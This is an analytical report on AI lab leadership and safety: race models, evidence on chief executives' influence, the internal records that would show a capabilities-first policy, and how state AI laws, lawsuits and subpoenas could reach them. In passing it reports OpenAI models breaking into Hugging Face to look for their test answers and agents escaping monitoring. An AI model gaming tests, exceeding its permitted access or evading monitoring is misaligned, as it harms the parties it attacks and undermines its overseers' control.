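| Teams | Enmity | Safety each team chooses | Risk of disaster |
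|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

The risk increases when teams know more about capabilities. In the first example, it rises from 50% to 67%, whether teams learn only their own capabilities or everyone's. One reason is that a leading team has to cut corners to stay ahead when it can see a rival close behind.

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a leader who never cuts corners, but we can work out what would happen from their assumptions. Suppose that in the same example one team always chooses total safety. If the other stays at 0.5, the careful team wins only one race in eight, and the risk of disaster falls only slightly, from 50% to 44%. But if the other team sees what its rival is doing, its best choice rises to about 0.82, because it no longer needs to take large risks to win. The risk of disaster then falls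 to about 12%. So one careful leader can make a large difference in this model, provided competitors notice and respond. Williams and Freund similarly argued that a pause at Anthropic might have moved others to act.

Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that the teams are alike, that only one can win, that each chooses its safety level once, and that precautions always slow a team down. Real labs release AI models repeatedly, answer to staff and governments, and sometimes find that safety work improves the product. Armstrong and colleagues didn't estimate any of the variables from actual companies, so their model shows only that competition could be enough to make labs reckless.

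Leaders still matter in the model, because enmity depends partly on personality, and in the two-team example halving it eliminates the risk. Musk's fear of DeepMind and Amodei's distrust of Altman are the kind of enmity that *e* represents. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams or merging them, and OpenAI's directors briefly considered a merger with Anthropic that weekend in 2023.

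### How much do chief executives matter?

Management researchers have warned for decades that people give leaders too much credit and too much blame. James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich called this "the romance of leadership" in a 1985 paper of that name. They found that newspapers wrote more about leadership at companies that were doing well. In their experiments, people who read short company descriptions were more likely to attribute a company's results to its leader when they were very good or very bad than when they were middling.

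OpenAI's results have been about as extreme as any company's, so both admirers and critics are likely to exaggerate Altman's part in them. The staff who thought the company couldn't survive without him and the colleagues who thought he was its whole problem may both have overestimated his influence, but that doesn't show his influence was small.

Other researchers have tried to measure a leader's influence by calculating how much of the variation in companies' profitability is associated with who is chief executive. Earlier estimates were often 10% to 20%. Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that most of this was luck, and that only about 4% to 5% could be distinguished from chance. For example, if profits were completely random and every chief executive served for five years, some would have five lucky years and others five unlucky ones. In a simple comparison of their averages, about a fifth of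 the variation would appear to be due to the chief executives, even though they had no effect on profits.

Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that Fitza had overstated the role of chance. They used a statistical method that makes more allowance for short, noisy periods in office, and put the effect at roughly 20%. Fitza answered that chance could inflate their estimate too. The dispute, which is partly about statistical technique, leaves a wide range of plausible estimates.

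Neither figure measures how much Altman or Amodei affects safety. Profits depend on customers, interest rates and other things a chief executive can't control, whereas a launch date depends on far fewer people. A leader might account for 5% of the variation in profits and still be almost entirely responsible for giving testers one week. The averages also come mostly from executives whom a board can dismiss. Zuckerberg and Musk hold voting control of their companies, and OpenAI's directors couldn't get rid of Altman even though they had the votes.

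### What attribution requires

To attribute a strategy to one leader, we need to show that the leader knew about the risk and had the power to choose otherwise. We also need some reason to think that another person in the same job would probably have acted differently. The table applies these conditions to four decisions.

| Decision | Did the leader know of the risk? | Could the leader have chosen otherwise? | Would another leader probably have acted differently? |
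|---|---|---|---|
| One week of tests for GPT-4o | Altman did, if he overruled staff who wanted more time, as a lawsuit alleges | Yes, by launching later | Quite possibly, since a short delay would have cost little |
| Too few chips for the Superalignment team | Murati knew of the shortage; it is unclear how much Altman knew | Yes, though other teams wanted the chips too | Probably, if Sutskever had been in charge |
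| Anthropic giving up its promise to hold back alone | Yes, the company described the risks itself | Yes, but the change also needed the board | Doubtful, since Google DeepMind already had a similar rule |
| Staying at the frontier at all | Yes, several leaders have warned of catastrophe | Partly, since staff and investors might have left | Probably not |

The narrower the decision, the easier it is to attribute to one leader. A critic who says that Altman rushed a particular test has less to prove than one who says that he caused the AI race.

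People disagree about whether leaders are still responsible when the third condition fails. Some argue that blaming a leader is pointless if almost anyone in the job would have done the same, because dismissing that person would put a similar one in the same position. They think people angry at the leader would do better to push for rules that bind every lab. This view appeals to anyone deciding what to do next because it focuses on what would change the outcome.

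The opposing view is that people are responsible for what they do, even if someone else would have done it. In a well-known 1973 example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, needs work and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams objected to the idea that George obviously ought to accept, because it treats his own part in the work as no different from anyone else's. Most lab leaders also have a weaker excuse than George, since they founded their companies and their launches add to the pressure they complain about.

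George could still defend taking the job if he did the work more slowly than his replacement would have. The leader of a careful lab can make the same argument, but would have to show that the lab slows the race down.

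## Who could obtain the missing records?

A court or a state attorney general could obtain most of the records that would show whether a lab has a capabilities-first policy. The new state laws on frontier AI give access to much less, because they mainly concern whether a lab follows a safety framework it wrote itself.

### Six kinds of record

Launch dates and resignations look much the same under every explanation. The records in this table should look different.

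| Record | What would suggest a directive | What would suggest something else |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power given to each team, by quarter | Safety's share falls after a decision by leaders and stays down | The share slips unevenly, or falls at several labs at once |
| Requests for chips or staff that managers refused | Managers refuse safety teams far more often than others | Every team hears "no" about equally often |
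| Release reviews, with overrides and reasons | The reasons would apply to any objection, such as "we can't move the date" | The reasons concern a particular test, and reviewers sometimes win |
| Bonus and promotion criteria | Leaders reward launches and reject proposals to reward justified delays | Criteria vary by manager, and nobody has considered their effect on safety |
| Board papers | Directors see that safety is losing ground and approve | Directors never receive the figures |
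| Drafts of framework changes | Someone deletes a rule because it would delay a launch | Testers ask for the change because a test doesn't work |

The refused requests would be especially useful, because OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team is hard to judge without them. Suppose a lab refused 70% of its safety teams' requests in a year. If it also refused 65% of requests from product teams, it was simply short of chips. If it refused only 20% of them, somebody was probably applying a preference. (The requests would have to be of similar size, since a team that asks for half the cluster will hear "no" more often.)

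The most important detail of a draft is its date. Dates could show, for instance, whether the convenient timing of Anthropic's new threshold for automated research in February 2026 was a coincidence. It probably was if drafts of the threshold were circulating the previous autumn, but coincidence is harder to believe if the first draft dates from the week when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6.

### What the state laws require

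The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires any frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act, finalized by the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of SB 53's text. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The governor of Illinois signed it in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

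All three laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fines. The table lists the main differences.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
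| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who handle the risk of critical incidents | None in the Act | Yes, for the same group |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

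These duties will create some useful evidence. A lab that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it has to commit to a reason early. In California and Illinois, a large lab must also let staff who handle catastrophic risk report danger anonymously. It must share those reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. A leader who later claimed not to have heard about a problem would have to explain what happened to the reports.

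Whistleblower protections are narrow. A finance manager who saw every refused request for chips would probably fall outside SB 53. California's general whistleblower law would still protect a report that the lab had broken the law, but favouring capabilities over safety isn't in itself illegal. SB 53 protects disclosures to officials and to colleagues who can act on them, but not to an outside group such as METR. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments removed contractors from its protection. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million and made risk assessments of models for internal use confidential. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York lawmakers dropped both whistleblower protections and audits from their final version.

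SB 53's definition of a critical incident is narrow too. Usually somebody must have been hurt, or a model must have deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of the year. OpenAI said, according to KQED, that the models reasoned the site might hold the answers to their test. So OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report the break-in.

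OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Fortune (2026). It wanted labs to monitor models in training for conduct that could breach a third party's security. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* lists no proposal for disclosing budgets or staffing.

### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman had said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards at that level, in case a model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas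 Project said OpenAI appeared to have launched the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that this one had not shown it could. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. It had relied on proxy tests and expert judgement, including that of its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before launch.

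California's Department of Justice would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no finding or penalty has become public.

The Safety Advisory Group's records could probably show whether OpenAI interpreted its rule honestly. If the group discussed the autonomy condition well before the launch, OpenAI was applying the rule as it understood it, but if the condition first came up after someone warned that the safeguards would cause a delay, OpenAI was interpreting the rule to fit the launch date.

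### How a lab could comply and still neglect safety

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor, since a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. Suppose a lab promises to test every model for four dangerous abilities and to add safeguards if it finds one, and it keeps this promise using 1% of its computing power. Then the chief executive orders managers in writing to halve that share and give the chips to a training run, and the testers barely finish the required tests. The lab has complied throughout, even though the order puts capabilities first. None of the three state laws requires it to publish the order or the percentage.

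An auditor in Illinois might notice a policy of putting capabilities before safety. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the lab, and the lab can't make payment depend on the result. The audit report must explain any material deviation from the law's requirements, including the rationale for it, and assess whether the senior staff in charge have real power. If executives regularly overruled a safety chief, the report ought to show it. But the auditor has a right only to materials "reasonably necessary" for checking compliance, and a lab could argue that its bonus rules and chip budgets aren't. The public sees a redacted report, and the state has no right to see more.

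Anthropic has volunteered for a similar check. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a third-party review about once a year, focused on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review would catch a late Risk Report but not necessarily a small budget. However, the policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee whether the work has enough resources, so a reviewer could reasonably ask what the officer requested and received. Most of the other big companies have promised less. In September 2026 their leaders signed a White House accord on "robust internal controls", but CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as voluntary.

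The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models deals with resources more directly. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that those that don't must show in some other way that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, as Stelling and colleagues note. They have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code also expects management to ensure that the people responsible for risk have appropriate staff, money and computing power. It sets no minimum. An official could ask how a lab had decided what was appropriate, but the public might never see the answer.

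New York may be able to obtain the missing records without passing another law. The RAISE Act lets the office that administers it consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. A requirement to report the share of computing power used for safety might qualify, and Anthropic has already proposed that labs publish how they allocate their computing power.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas

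Someone who sues a lab can seek much more through discovery, the stage before trial when each side demands documents and questions witnesses. They can ask for almost anything relevant to their claims. Many of the exhibits in *Musk v. Altman* came out this way, and they were mostly about money and control because the claims were too.

State attorneys general can demand records before they sue. In autumn 2026, California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving its models (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena compels a company to provide information but doesn't mean the company has broken the law, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

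California sued OpenAI in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed the Hugging Face breach on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". His office also said that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

Bonta's accusation is serious, but it is about culture, and the state has yet to prove it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges its facts on "information and belief", meaning the state thinks they are true but doesn't know them first-hand. Fortune (2026) reported that Florida had sued OpenAI and Altman in June, accusing the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. But in that complaint, the Florida Attorney General claims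 personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements.

Discovery could show whether either state is right. California alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models while experimenting with them, and that it missed signs that its agents had escaped. Its lawyers can therefore ask who decided how much monitoring to pay for, and whether anyone asked for more. California has sued the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company, which should help its lawyers get documents from both boards. But it can win on public nuisance or unfair competition without proving there was a directive, so its lawyers may not look very hard for one. The two sides could also settle before OpenAI discloses much, or the judge could seal the most sensitive documents.

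OpenAI says it has worked openly to fix the problem, and that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That defense doesn't excuse an insecure testing environment, but it points to a limit on what the case can reveal. We would need the same records from OpenAI's rivals, who aren't defendants, to separate competitive pressure from the choices of OpenAI's leaders.

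A legislative committee could request records from all the labs at once. Committees of the US Congress can subpoena documents and witnesses without accusing anyone of breaking the law, as long as the inquiry serves a legislative purpose, and they can publish what they find. A House committee collected roughly 600,000 pages from Boeing, the aviation regulator and others for its 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which had crashed. But the majority party usually controls the subpoenas, and a company that resists one can delay for a long time.

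### Secrecy and the habit of not writing things down

Labs object that disclosure would expose trade secrets and weaken security, and they are right about some records. A release review may explain how to get past a model's safeguards, and a rival could learn a lot about a lab's plans from its current chip budget. But disclosing a bonus formula would not weaken security, and a competitor would learn very little from the share of computing power a lab gave to safety two years ago.

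The state laws deal with this objection by letting labs redact what they publish if they describe and justify the cuts as far as they safely can and keep the removed information for five years. Illinois also lets a lab restrict its auditors' note-taking and require them to read documents on its premises. The same arrangement could work for chip budgets. An auditor would check the full figures, and the public would see only the percentage that goes to safety.

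Courts can punish people who destroy documents they have been ordered to keep, as happened to executives at Philip Morris, but it is harder to stop leaders who expect a subpoena from writing less down. An executive generally has no duty to record why a safety reviewer lost an argument. Sutskever was already using disappearing messages in 2023. A lab can also hold its most awkward discussions with its lawyers, whose advice is usually privileged.

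Some records are harder for a lab to avoid keeping than others. It can't run a huge cluster of chips without written records, so it will probably have logs of who asked for chips and who got them. It also has to tell staff the bonus criteria if it wants the criteria to influence them. The reasons for overruling a reviewer are much easier to leave unwritten, and they may be the best evidence. A legislature could require whoever approves a launch to sign a short statement of each safety objection and the reason for rejecting it. Many of these statements would be bland, but the reviewers would know whether they were true, and a court could question the reviewers under oath.
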